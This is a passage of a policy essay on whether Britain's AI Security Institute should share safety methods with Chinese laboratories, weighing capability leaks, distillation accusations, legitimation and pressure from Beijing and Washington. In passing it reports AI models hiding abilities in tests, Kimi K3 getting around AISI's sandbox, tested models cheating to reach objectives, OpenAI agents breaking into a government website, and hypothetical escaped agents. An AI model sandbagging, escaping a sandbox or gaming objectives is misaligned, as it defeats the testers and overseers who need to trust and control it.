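### A trade-off in numbers

Sharing is worthwhile when it reduces expected harm by more than the rival's speed-up costs. In a simple form:

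fall in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > weeks of speed-up × cost of each week

Suppose AISI has an unpublished method for detecting when a model deliberately performs badly in tests. A Chinese laboratory would like to learn it. The method would help the laboratory to notice a deceptive model, but also to recover abilities that the model had been hiding. The following figures are invented:

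- Over the next year there is a 2% chance that one of the laboratory's models causes a disaster costing Britain £20 billion. With the method, the chance falls to 1.5%.
- The method brings the laboratory's next model forward by two weeks.
- Each week costs Britain £30 million, because companies have less time to repair their systems and Britain's allies lose part of their lead.

Expected harm falls by 0.5% of £20 billion, or £100 million. The speed-up costs £60 million, so sharing leaves Britain £40 million better off.

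| Estimate | Starting value | Sharing stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 0.5 percentage points | Below 0.3 points |
| Cost of the disaster | £20 billion | Below £12 billion |
| Speed-up | 2 weeks | Above about 3.3 weeks |
| Cost of each week | £30 million | Above £50 million |

An error in any one of these estimates would change the answer if it were a factor of about 1.7 in the unfavourable direction. The least certain estimate is therefore the most worrying, and for a testing method that is probably the speed-up. Officials might see a 90% chance that the method saves the laboratory one week and a 10% chance that it solves a much larger problem and saves 26 weeks. The average saving is then 3.5 weeks, and the average cost is £105 million. In that case Britain should keep the method to itself, even though sharing it would probably have turned out well.

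AISI could try to narrow this estimate with an experiment. It could give two teams of engineers the same open-weight model, let only one team use the safety method, and compare the two models' capabilities after a month. A team in London wouldn't work exactly like one in Hangzhou, but the result would probably be more accurate than a guess.

It is just as doubtful that sharing alignment methods would reduce the chance of disaster. AISI's directors wrote in November, according to The Straits Times, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A laboratory might rely on a method that worked on this year's model and release a stronger model that it would otherwise have held back. Sharing the method would then raise the chance of disaster, and would not be justified however small the speed-up.

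The US government would also probably value each week more highly. If a week of the American lead is worth £60 million, the speed-up costs £120 million and sharing is a mistake. British and American officials could therefore agree on every technical detail and still disagree about whether to share the method.

### What AISI holds for American developers

American companies have given the AI Security Institute (AISI) some information in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access that included "non-public tooling and safeguard details", according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its testers used this access to look for weaknesses, which they and the companies then tried to fix. AISI therefore probably holds accounts of how particular safeguards work and how people have got past them.

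That material would be valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse or copy an American model. AISI can lock up the documents, but it has less control over what its staff have learned. At a workshop, a Chinese engineer might ask why British testers give an agent so many attempts at a task. An honest answer might depend on what happened with a model that Anthropic has not yet released, and even a refusal to answer can be a clue. The tester may also no longer remember which lessons came from published work and which from a confidential test.

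Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, so one that suspected a leak to China could stop sharing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Suppose teaching the method brings a 1% chance that AISI loses its access to American models, and that ministers value this access at £5 billion. The expected cost is £50 million, which turns the earlier £40 million gain into a £10 million loss. AISI could lose access even if no secret reached Beijing, because an American company would only have to believe that one had.

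AISI could reduce the risk by working with Chinese testers only on open-weight models. Both sides could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, run an agreed test and compare the results, without using anything an American company had supplied in confidence. AISI's staff might still reveal techniques they had learned from closed American models. AISI could send staff who had never worked on confidential tests, but they would tend to be its least experienced. It could also show the American developers the agenda beforehand, though that would give them some say over British diplomacy.

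### Do Chinese companies learn more by other routes?

Supporters of engagement can object that this care is excessive, because Chinese companies have much better sources than a workshop with AISI. Anyone can read AISI's published research. Chinese scientists also work directly with American ones. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

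People carry knowledge when they change jobs. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models and was adopted by developers around the world. An engineer who moves from such a laboratory to a Chinese company brings years of experience, far more than a delegation could learn in an afternoon visit.

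American companies also release some open-weight models, which Chinese developers can study and adapt. Chinese developers can learn from closed models too, by distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers and training their own model to imitate them. Distillation is common and often legitimate. For example, a company may distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

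On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hid who the customer was. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not say it had ordered them.

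China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also said that distillation was common practice worldwide, including in the United States, which defends the method more than it denies that Chinese companies had used it on American models.

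The accusation has some support from Anthropic, one of the companies affected, which said it had disrupted further attacks from seven China-based laboratories since first reporting the problem in February, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. But Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and parts of the agencies' account are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain this. The agencies also include one of OpenAI's open-weight models in Moonshot's list, although anyone may download it.

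If even half of the accusations are true, Chinese companies have gained far more capability from American products than they could from a few meetings with AISI. RAND's partial answer is that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. A large leak doesn't justify adding a small one, but it makes the small one less important. Restricting safety talks is also a poor substitute for stopping fake accounts.

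If China would learn a method anyway, sharing it brings less benefit as well as less risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the laboratory in the earlier example would soon have worked out AISI's method for itself. Sharing then accounts for only a fifth of the fall in expected harm (£20 million) and a fifth of the speed-up (£12 million). It is still worthwhile, but the net benefit is only £8 million.

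The case for sharing is stronger if Chinese developers can easily get abilities elsewhere but can't easily get safeguards, and there are signs of this. The agencies say DeepSeek and Moonshot extracted abilities including software engineering, mathematics and the skills agents need, but they list no safeguards. AISI also found DeepSeek's V4-Pro willing to attempt most hacking tasks. Helping such a company train its models to refuse dangerous requests would give it something it seems not to have copied, and would do little to make the models more capable.

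The objection fails for AISI's confidential material. According to Anthropic, the distillation attacks targeted models already on general sale, whereas AISI tests some models before release. A distiller also sees only a model's answers, not how the developer spots suspicious customers or which signs lead it to subtly alter answers to make them less useful for training. The American agencies recommend altering answers in this way, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* shows that Britain is looking for similar defences. These defences work best when their targets don't know the details, and several of the Chinese companies AISI might most want to talk to about safety are on the agencies' list.

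## Whether engagement legitimises Beijing

Engagement can help the Chinese government even if its engineers learn nothing from it. Liz Truss made this objection in October 2023, when she asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley. She said Beijing had used technology "to aid its oppression of millions" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). She also thought the concerns that led ministers to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks should have influenced who was invited.

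Critics of engagement tend to treat three claims as one: that it excuses China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, that it gives Beijing influence over global rules, and that it treats a state that attacks British networks as a safety partner. Each claim has different evidence and a different remedy. For example, a private meeting with no agreed text would give Beijing hardly any influence over global rules, but it could still look like forgiveness for hacking.

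### Surveillance and repression

Truss wrote that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and saw it as a means of state control, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. Plenty of evidence supports her. In Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, police have used software that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick people out for investigation. Bob Seely, then a Conservative MP on the foreign affairs committee, feared that rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened.

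The worry about inviting China to AI safety summits is that a government which wants it at the next one has a reason to say less about Xinjiang, and that Chinese officials can cite the invitation as a sign that other countries don't much mind what happens there. The summits themselves don't make China's surveillance cameras work better.

Supporters of engagement reply that talking about a specific danger doesn't imply approval of anything else. History mostly supports them. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, while American and Soviet negotiators were discussing nuclear weapons in Geneva, and few people took those talks as an endorsement of Soviet prisons.

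But if Britain and China keep to a narrow agenda whenever they discuss AI, they may give the impression that repression isn't an AI problem. Bias and freedom of speech are outside AISI's remit, so a surveillance system that reliably does what the police want would raise no concern. It would also satisfy Xi's demand that AI remain under human control.

General language about rights is a weak defence against this. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognises that the protection of human rights needs to be addressed. Nine days after the summit, China's ambassador to Britain wrote in The Times that AI should be fair regardless of ethnicity or belief (Zheng (2023), in *We will work with global community on AI*). Such language will not much constrain a government that can write this while policing Xinjiang as it does. Whenever Britain talks to China about safety, it would do better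 to say plainly that the talks cover catastrophic risk and that it objects to the surveillance.

### Influence over global rules

Seely expected open and closed societies to compete for "countries in the middle", such as India and those of the Middle East and South America. He still thought Sunak's invitation to China was "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what others did and then go its own way, but he didn't want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

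China was already going its own way. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the summit, and a day after the United States had updated its chip controls. It opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House took as a reference to those controls. In his article, ambassador Zheng Zeguang used the attention that Bletchley had attracted to present the initiative to British readers. Among its 11 proposals were that:

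- countries should respect each other's sovereignty, and obey local laws when they supply AI abroad;
- nobody should form exclusive groups to obstruct another country's progress in AI;
- developing countries should have a greater say, and the United Nations should discuss setting up an international AI institution.

The first two would be awkward for Britain if they became accepted rules. Beijing could call British criticism of Chinese surveillance a breach of sovereignty, and it could call allies that agree on export controls an exclusive group. Both sound harmless in a speech, so a British negotiator focused mainly on runaway agents might accept them in a joint text without much thought.

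China has since turned its proposals into institutions. In July 2025 it proposed an action plan for global AI governance and an international cooperation body, according to China Daily. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) launched in Shanghai a year later. At the launch, Xi promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and called for AI to be a "symphony" rather than one country's solo performance, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Two weeks later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the United Nations the platform for major decisions on AI governance, China Daily (2026) reported.

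"Governance" in these proposals covers much more than preventing disasters. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* describes the Chinese approach as balancing innovation, security and development, rather than only controlling risk. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, even counts the open release of Kimi K3 towards the foundations of good governance. Kimi K3 got around AISI's sandbox, and British testers worry about releases of this kind. A British minister who praised China's "contribution to AI governance" would also be praising that release.

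### What Beijing gains from Britain

China doesn't need Britain to give it a platform. It has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, its own AI organisation and some of the world's most widely used open-weight models. But an American ally with a respected testing institute is a rarer partner, and Britain's participation would make it harder for Washington to argue that responsible countries keep their distance from China on AI.

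Beijing has wanted this engagement from the beginning. Six weeks before the Bletchley summit, the state-owned China Daily published *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). A year later, China's leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley's role in international AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay arguing for engagement.

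The *Keynote Address by Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang* (2025) shows how praise for engagement can become an argument against the restrictions. Zheng spoke to a business audience in May 2025, six days before the two governments' AI dialogue in Beijing. He cited China's attendance at Bletchley as an example of the two countries' exchanges on AI and invited Britain to send a senior delegation to that summer's AI conference in Shanghai. He then complained that some people in Britain "overstretch the concept of national security" and try to disrupt scientific exchanges. He said more dialogue between the governments would create "a more favourable political and policy environment" for cooperation in AI and other areas.

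Ambassador Zheng was expressing a hope, and it hasn't obviously come true, since Britain joined the American-led declaration on AI supply chains eighteen months later. But people who want to keep safety cooperation separate from technology competition should take his speech seriously, because he does not treat the two as separate. He sees contact partly as a way to change the political climate in which ministers decide what to restrict.

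State media can also use the reputations of individuals and universities. In Global Times' *China, West need to cooperate on setting global AI governing standards*, Sam Daws, who advises an AI governance programme at Oxford, said WAICO could help developing countries to adopt AI and support the UN's development goals. He also said this help should be coordinated with international partners and follow priorities set by the recipient countries. This is sensible advice, and academics who refuse all Chinese interviews have less chance to give it. But many readers will mainly notice that an adviser at Oxford thinks well of the new organisation.

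Britain gets some standing in return. Liu, the institute director who met Yvette Cooper in Shenzhen, wrote that Britain's strengths in science, law and governance could help to "shape the rules of a new era". Such recognition is uncommon for a country with few frontier developers, and ministers may enjoy it enough to continue with meetings that produce nothing else.

### Would exclusion have worked better?

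China attended the Bletchley summit and built rival institutions anyway, which counts against the warning, common among supporters of engagement, that it will build them if Britain shuts it out. It might have built them faster, or found more countries willing to join, if Sunak had withdrawn the invitation. Britain also excluded China from the session on testing, so nobody knows what fuller inclusion would have done. But attending one summit was never likely to make Beijing give up its own plans.

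A better argument for engagement is that Brazil and Indonesia can deal with WAICO whether or not British officials talk to Chinese ones, so a British boycott wouldn't stop China from influencing them. Britain has a better chance of competing for their attention if it offers them something different. Chatham House argues that Beijing and Washington are both preoccupied with who may have AI models and pay too little attention to what the models do. AISI studies what they do. In July 2026 it published research showing that every model it had tested would sometimes cheat to achieve an objective, which is useful for Indonesia to know whether it buys AI from American or Chinese companies.

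Whether engagement legitimises Beijing also depends largely on who is hosting. At Bletchley, Britain set the agenda, decided which sessions China could attend and got the declaration it wanted. China would have those advantages in Shanghai. According to Zheng, Britain has already attended a meeting of a Chinese-hosted group on helping other countries to develop AI. Sending officials to listen carries little risk, but a British minister on stage at a WAICO summit would probably do more for Beijing's standing than Wu Zhaohui's speech did at Bletchley.

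### Treating a hostile state as a safety partner

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said in 2023 that engaging with China "only makes us look weak" and that the government's stance smelled of appeasement. He called the decision to invite China to Bletchley "astonishing". The charge of weakness is hardest to answer on hacking, because the evidence of Chinese hacking comes from the British government itself.

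In August 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners from 12 other countries linked three Chinese technology companies to a hacking campaign that had run since at least 2021. Its targets worldwide included governments, telecommunications and military infrastructure, and some of the activity was in Britain. On 9 December, the Foreign Office sanctioned two other companies. It said that i-Soon had targeted over 80 government and private computer systems around the world, and that Integrity Tech had run a covert network and helped others carry out attacks, including on British public-sector systems.

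Both are private companies. According to the UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies* (2025), the NCSC thinks it "almost certain" that the wider network of such firms, which includes data brokers and hackers for hire, supports operations linked to the Chinese state. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The judgement covers the industry as a whole and doesn't show that a ministry ordered each attack.

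The NCSC's warnings became more pointed in 2026. In June its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents in the year to May that affected critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it. About 75% had suspected links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure covers Russia, Iran and others as well as China, so it doesn't measure Chinese hacking alone.

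In November Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. "Highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that China and Russia would use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, Eastern Eye reported in *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

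These assessments of what China wants and could do are not evidence that it has already used AI against a British power station. The NCSC separately predicted that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. Criminals carry out most ransomware attacks, so this is not necessarily a forecast about China.

Cancelling AI safety talks would probably do little to deter Chinese hacking. Beijing has less reason to stop if hacking has no diplomatic consequences, but its intelligence services probably don't value the talks much. They are unlikely to give up access to another government's files to keep talks about runaway AI agents going. Sanctions at least fall on the companies involved, and Britain can impose them without ending the talks.

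Trust is a more serious problem. If the two governments set up a channel for reporting escaped AI agents and Chinese hackers then broke into a British water company, Beijing could use the channel to blame an agent that had escaped from a laboratory. London might struggle to disprove this for several days and hold off retaliating in the meantime. The channel could therefore add to the deniability that the Chinese state already gets from hackers for hire.

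Britain could limit the danger by agreeing in advance that any government reporting an accident must hand over the agent's records, help to shut the agent down and accept responsibility for the damage. A government could falsify the records, but it would struggle to produce a convincing set quickly. If it refused to provide any, London would have reason to doubt its account.

### Criticising and negotiating at once

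When it announced the December sanctions, the Foreign Office said that robustly challenging threats enabled Britain to pursue cooperation where it was in the national interest. Some foreign policy specialists agree that the two are compatible. When Starmer's government approved a new Chinese embassy in London in January, critics saw it as a security threat. RUSI's *Concerns over the new Chinese embassy are overwrought* (2026) replied that the approval did not contradict Starmer's promise to put national security first, and that he was right to visit China.

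Beijing protested in both capitals about the sanctions and accused Britain of "political manipulation", according to Free Malaysia Today (2025). Seven weeks later it received Starmer. Just before the visit, the ambassador welcomed it in another article in The Times, *China and Britain don't see eye to eye* (Zheng, 2026), and argued that the two countries still shared many interests. Cooper also combined the two approaches in June, when she raised AI safety and, on the same trip, promised to keep pressing the case of Jimmy Lai, the pro-democracy publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong.

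China responded more pointedly to the NCSC's November warning. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused Britain of using old claims about cyber attacks to suppress China's AI development. She said this would damage Britain's "credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Burnham hopes to bring credibility on AI safety to the G20, and later that month he set out his plans for its 2027 presidency, as the Cyprus Mail reported. Mao was in effect telling him that he would lose some of that credibility by speaking openly about Chinese hacking.

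He can safely ignore her for now. But the pressure will grow as the Manchester summit approaches, and it may come as suggestions rather than an order to keep quiet. An official might propose delaying a report until after a preparatory meeting, or replacing "China" with "state actors", and each change would seem too small to argue about.

### What evidence would show legitimation

Critics can easily allege that engagement legitimises Beijing, because approval is largely a matter of impression. The claim would be easier to judge if critics and ministers agreed on what to look for.

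| Possible sign | What would count | Known evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softer criticism | Ministers say less about hacking, Xinjiang or Hong Kong in order to protect AI talks | The sanctions and the NCSC's warning both came after the 2025 AI dialogue |
| Altered wording | Britain accepts a text that drops human rights or condemns "exclusive groups" | Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, which China signed |
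| Use by Beijing | Chinese officials cite British participation when they argue against restrictions | Zheng did so in May 2025 |
| Weaker restrictions | Ministers relax or delay a control to keep China at the table | Britain joined the supply-chain declaration in November 2026 |

Of these four signs, Beijing's use of British participation is the only one with a clear example. There is evidence against the other three, but it comes from a few cases and can't rule out quieter concessions.

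Some evidence is ambiguous. The supply-chain declaration never names China, which could mean Britain softened its position. But the United States signed the same text shortly before Trump met Xi, so Britain's interest in AI safety talks probably doesn't explain the omission. Cooper wanted the United Nations involved in setting global AI standards, which is close to China's position. She may have been making a concession, but Britain has supported UN bodies for decades without prompting from Beijing.

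Even a clear softening in British statements about China would be hard to attribute to AI safety talks. Starmer went to Beijing largely for trade, which gives a government a much stronger reason to be polite than talks about runaway AI agents do. Researchers could compare British statements with those of an ally that trades with China on a similar scale but has no AI dialogue with it. They could also check which subjects ministers had become quieter about. The AI talks would be a plausible cause if ministers said less about Chinese hacking and AI surveillance but stayed as blunt about Hong Kong, while trade would be the more likely cause if they became quieter about everything.

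## Pressure from Beijing and Washington

Even if Britain prevented capability leaks and kept criticising Beijing, it could still fail to separate safety cooperation from technological competition, because other governments can tie the two together without its agreement, a tactic known as linkage. China can refuse to discuss safety until Britain eases a restriction. The United States, whose companies supply most of the unreleased models that AISI tests, can press Britain to keep its distance from China.

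A threat to suspend talks is not always worth making. Suppose AI talks are worth 2 points a month to Beijing, and it would gain 60 points if Britain dropped a restriction. A six-month suspension would lose Beijing 12 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a concession by more than 20 percentage points. If the talks were worth 10 points a month, the same suspension would lose Beijing 60 points, as much as the concession is worth, so Beijing could not come out ahead.

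The numbers are invented, but they show why ministers shouldn't reveal how much they want the talks. Britain is safest if Beijing values the talks and doubts that Britain would make concessions to keep them. However, governments also break off talks to show anger, without expecting anything in return.

### What Beijing has asked for

When Wang Yi met Yvette Cooper in June 2026, he said China hoped Britain would give Chinese companies a "fair, just and non-discriminatory business environment", according to Global Times (2026). He also asked Britain to foster a good atmosphere for deeper cooperation, but did not say that either depended on the other.

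Britain could meet part of Wang's request by explaining its decisions better. Meeting all of it would be hard, because investment screening treats buyers differently according to the risk they pose, and ministers call in Chinese-linked deals far more often than others. In May 2025, China's ambassador made a related complaint that Britain stretches the idea of national security too far. Narrowing the definition would affect every restriction that relies on it, so it would be a much larger concession than treating a particular company more fairly.

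Chinese officials do bring technology controls into discussions of AI safety. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, they protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. But there seems to be no public case of Beijing refusing to discuss AI safety until another government lifted a control, and China has often kept talking soon after new ones:

- In October 2022 the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Little more than five weeks later, Xi Jinping agreed to restart climate talks with Washington.
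- In October 2023 it tightened those controls. Within a month China had attended the Bletchley summit, and Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden to hold talks on AI.

Beijing may have set conditions in private, which could explain why the Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. But the mismatch between American engineers and Chinese diplomats may be enough to explain that.

China used rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, to force Washington to retreat on a technology control. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

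That linkage worked, but it did not involve AI safety talks. Britain also relies on Chinese rare earths, so Beijing could use them to pressure Britain over its restrictions without touching the AI dialogue. Ending the talks would be a much weaker threat than restricting rare earths.

### What earlier disputes interrupted

China has suspended talks on other shared dangers, and Britain has let its own dialogues with China lapse.

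| Dispute | What stopped | What carried on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan in August 2022 | US-China talks on climate, drug trafficking and several military subjects | Contact between leaders and foreign ministers | About three months for climate; about 15 for drugs and the military dialogues |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, cited by China in July 2024 | US-China consultations on nuclear arms control, after one round | Military contacts and meetings between leaders | At least six months |
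| Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong, from 2019 | Britain's main economic and strategic dialogues with China | Climate diplomacy, and China's attendance at Bletchley | More than five years |

The climate case is the most discouraging for supporters of engagement. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States to punish Washington for something unrelated, even though China is badly exposed to floods and heat and had as good a reason to talk as it had in July. A shared interest gives both sides a reason to resume talks, but it doesn't guarantee that the talks will continue during a quarrel.

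Sun Xiaobo, who chaired the 2025 AI dialogue with Britain, had led the Chinese side at the only round of nuclear arms-control consultations with the United States, in November 2023. The following July, China's foreign ministry put off a second round and blamed American arms sales. That round had still not taken place when Biden left office six months later.

Yet in November 2024, during that suspension, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites their agreement as a forerunner of the broader understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached two years later. The 2024 agreement shows that two governments can settle on a safety principle while a closely related channel is suspended.

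But a principle is much easier to agree on than regular consultations. The 2024 statement did not require either president to reveal how many weapons he had or let anyone inspect them. It is encouraging if Britain wants Beijing to endorse human control of AI, but the suspended consultations are a closer parallel to having AISI's testers compare results with Chinese testers every few months.

Britain was responsible for much of the freeze in its own talks with China. The Economic and Financial Dialogue met in June 2019 and not again until January 2025. The foreign ministers' Strategic Dialogue stopped for even longer, from July 2018 to February 2025. The pandemic made meetings harder, but Britain also had little wish to hold them after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. If a future crackdown had the same effect, British ministers might suspend the AI talks before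 Beijing did.

China attended the Bletchley summit during that freeze. It had its own reasons to be there, and a summit with many guests doesn't require two governments to be on good terms. Safety discussions may therefore survive poor relations better in multilateral meetings than in a bilateral dialogue, although multilateral meetings are worse places to discuss a particular model.

Two of the three suspensions began over Taiwan and one mainly over Hong Kong; none began over a technology control. Relaxing a chip restriction would therefore have done little to protect the talks, because Beijing could accept the concession and still suspend them over a parliamentary visit to Taipei. However, three cases are too few to establish a reliable rule, and suspensions attract more attention than dialogues that continue.

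A three-month interruption could also do more damage in AI than in climate policy. Chinese models are only months behind the frontier in hacking, so a suspension of safety talks could take up most of the time defenders have to prepare. The two governments might also need a channel for urgent warnings at any point during it.

### AISI's dependence on American companies

Washington has a different kind of power over Britain, through AISI's access to American models. AISI can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. The American government has authority over those developers and buys from some of them.

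In September 2026, the Armenian news site mitk.am reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. The report appeared while Burnham was in New York to promote Britain as a leader in AI safety. It doesn't name a source for the instruction, so it needs better confirmation. A British government spokesperson did not deny the report, and said that Britain would keep working closely with the United States on testing.

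Even a delay in American clearance could seriously weaken testing. If a developer allows four weeks for outside testing before a release and clearance takes three, AISI has one week to find dangerous abilities, report them and check whether the developer has fixed the problem. AISI could continue testing after the release, but the public would already have access to the model.

The reported reason for the instruction was the safety of American systems, and the account does not connect it to Britain's talks with China. The instruction is therefore evidence that Washington could restrict AISI's access, but not that it has done so to influence British policy toward Beijing. British officials planning a technical exchange with a Chinese laboratory would still have to consider that Washington might restrict access for that purpose.

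The British government already seems cautious about offending Washington. In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the United Nations on frontier AI safety and human control. Britain and the United States did not join. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said it wanted more international cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House. If that is right, Washington influenced British policy without having to make a threat.

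Australia's behaviour suggests that Britain may be too cautious. Australia is also a close American ally, and it signed both the September declaration and the American-led supply-chain declaration in November. It had a stronger reason to act than Britain, since OpenAI's agents had just broken into one of its government websites, and it had less to lose because it has less early access to American models. But Washington still accepted Australia's signature in November, despite the one in September.

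Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worries instead that France, Canada and the European Union could push Britain aside if it holds back. She calls AISI Britain's main strength and says weakening it would undermine Britain's claim to lead on safety. Britain therefore has to protect AISI's access to American models. But if ministers do so by refusing to sign anything Washington dislikes, other countries may stop seeing Britain as an honest broker.

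Aled Lloyd Owen, who works for a non-profit that studies responsible AI, thinks Burnham's call for common standards gives Xi an opportunity to show how much Washington and its allies disagree. A British proposal that Beijing accepts and Washington rejects could help China even if nobody carries it out.

### What Britain signed in San Francisco

The declaration that Britain signed on 15 November 2026 is part of Pax Silica. The US State Department launched this initiative in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and energy. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration, which refers to Donald Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy.

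The November text, the San Francisco Declaration, sets out what its signatories should protect. They stress cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control, according to the State Department statement in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The word "respective" helps Britain because it implies that each country enforces its own rules and need not copy American ones.

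They also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on:

- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

The declaration has no obvious way to force a signatory to do anything. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have called the wider initiative non-binding and unfocused. He counted 24 countries in it, plus the European Union and Taiwan, but only ten countries signed the declaration in San Francisco. Britain apparently had some freedom to stay out, unless Washington invited only a few members to sign.

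How the working groups interpret "sensitive technologies" could affect AI safety work more than the declaration itself. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the definition covers knowledge as well as goods and software, where these are essential to AI supply chains and would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage.

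A published test of whether a model lies to its users is very unlikely to qualify, but an unpublished method for getting more hacking ability out of a model might, if a working group defined "supply chain" broadly. British officials would then find it harder to share the method with Beijing, even if British export law allowed it. Britain should argue in the working groups for a written exception for incident warnings and published safety research, before someone else proposes a definition that includes them.

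Beijing's reply was mild. Tseng reports that Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI a shared asset of humanity. Asked whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication about their meeting. She did not threaten to end talks on AI safety with any of the signatories.

### The American chip rule

China objected more strongly to a US Commerce Department rule against Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries. The department released the rule on 16 November, the day after the signing. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day.

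Earlier rules mainly controlled where the chips went. Under the new one, a supplier also needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips.

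Under the rule, a British data centre that already owned the chips would need American permission before it began renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also counts access through a middleman and adds together the computing power of data centres that share workloads. The data centre's owners would therefore have to find out who ultimately controlled their customers.

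Most joint safety tests would probably stay well below the limit. If AISI let Moonshot's engineers use 50 such chips for a week, the engineers would have less than a tenth of the permitted computing power, unless the same data centre was already renting a lot of computing power to Moonshot. AISI's own tests of Kimi K3 probably wouldn't count, because AISI is not a Chinese company and would not be working for one.

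The political effect could be larger. A Chinese company turned away by a data centre in Wales may accuse Britain of discrimination, even though the data centre was obeying an American rule. Wang could then cite the case when he next asks for fair treatment. London can't remove the rule, so it could only offer him an explanation.

Singapore's experience should also worry British ministers, because it shows that signing up to Washington's supply-chain policy doesn't protect an ally from Washington's restrictions. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and under the next day's rule it became one of five countries whose imports of advanced chips would need an American licence. The Commerce Department cited the risk that buyers would divert the chips. The rule exempts companies headquartered in America but not Singaporean ones.

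### Washington's own talks with Beijing

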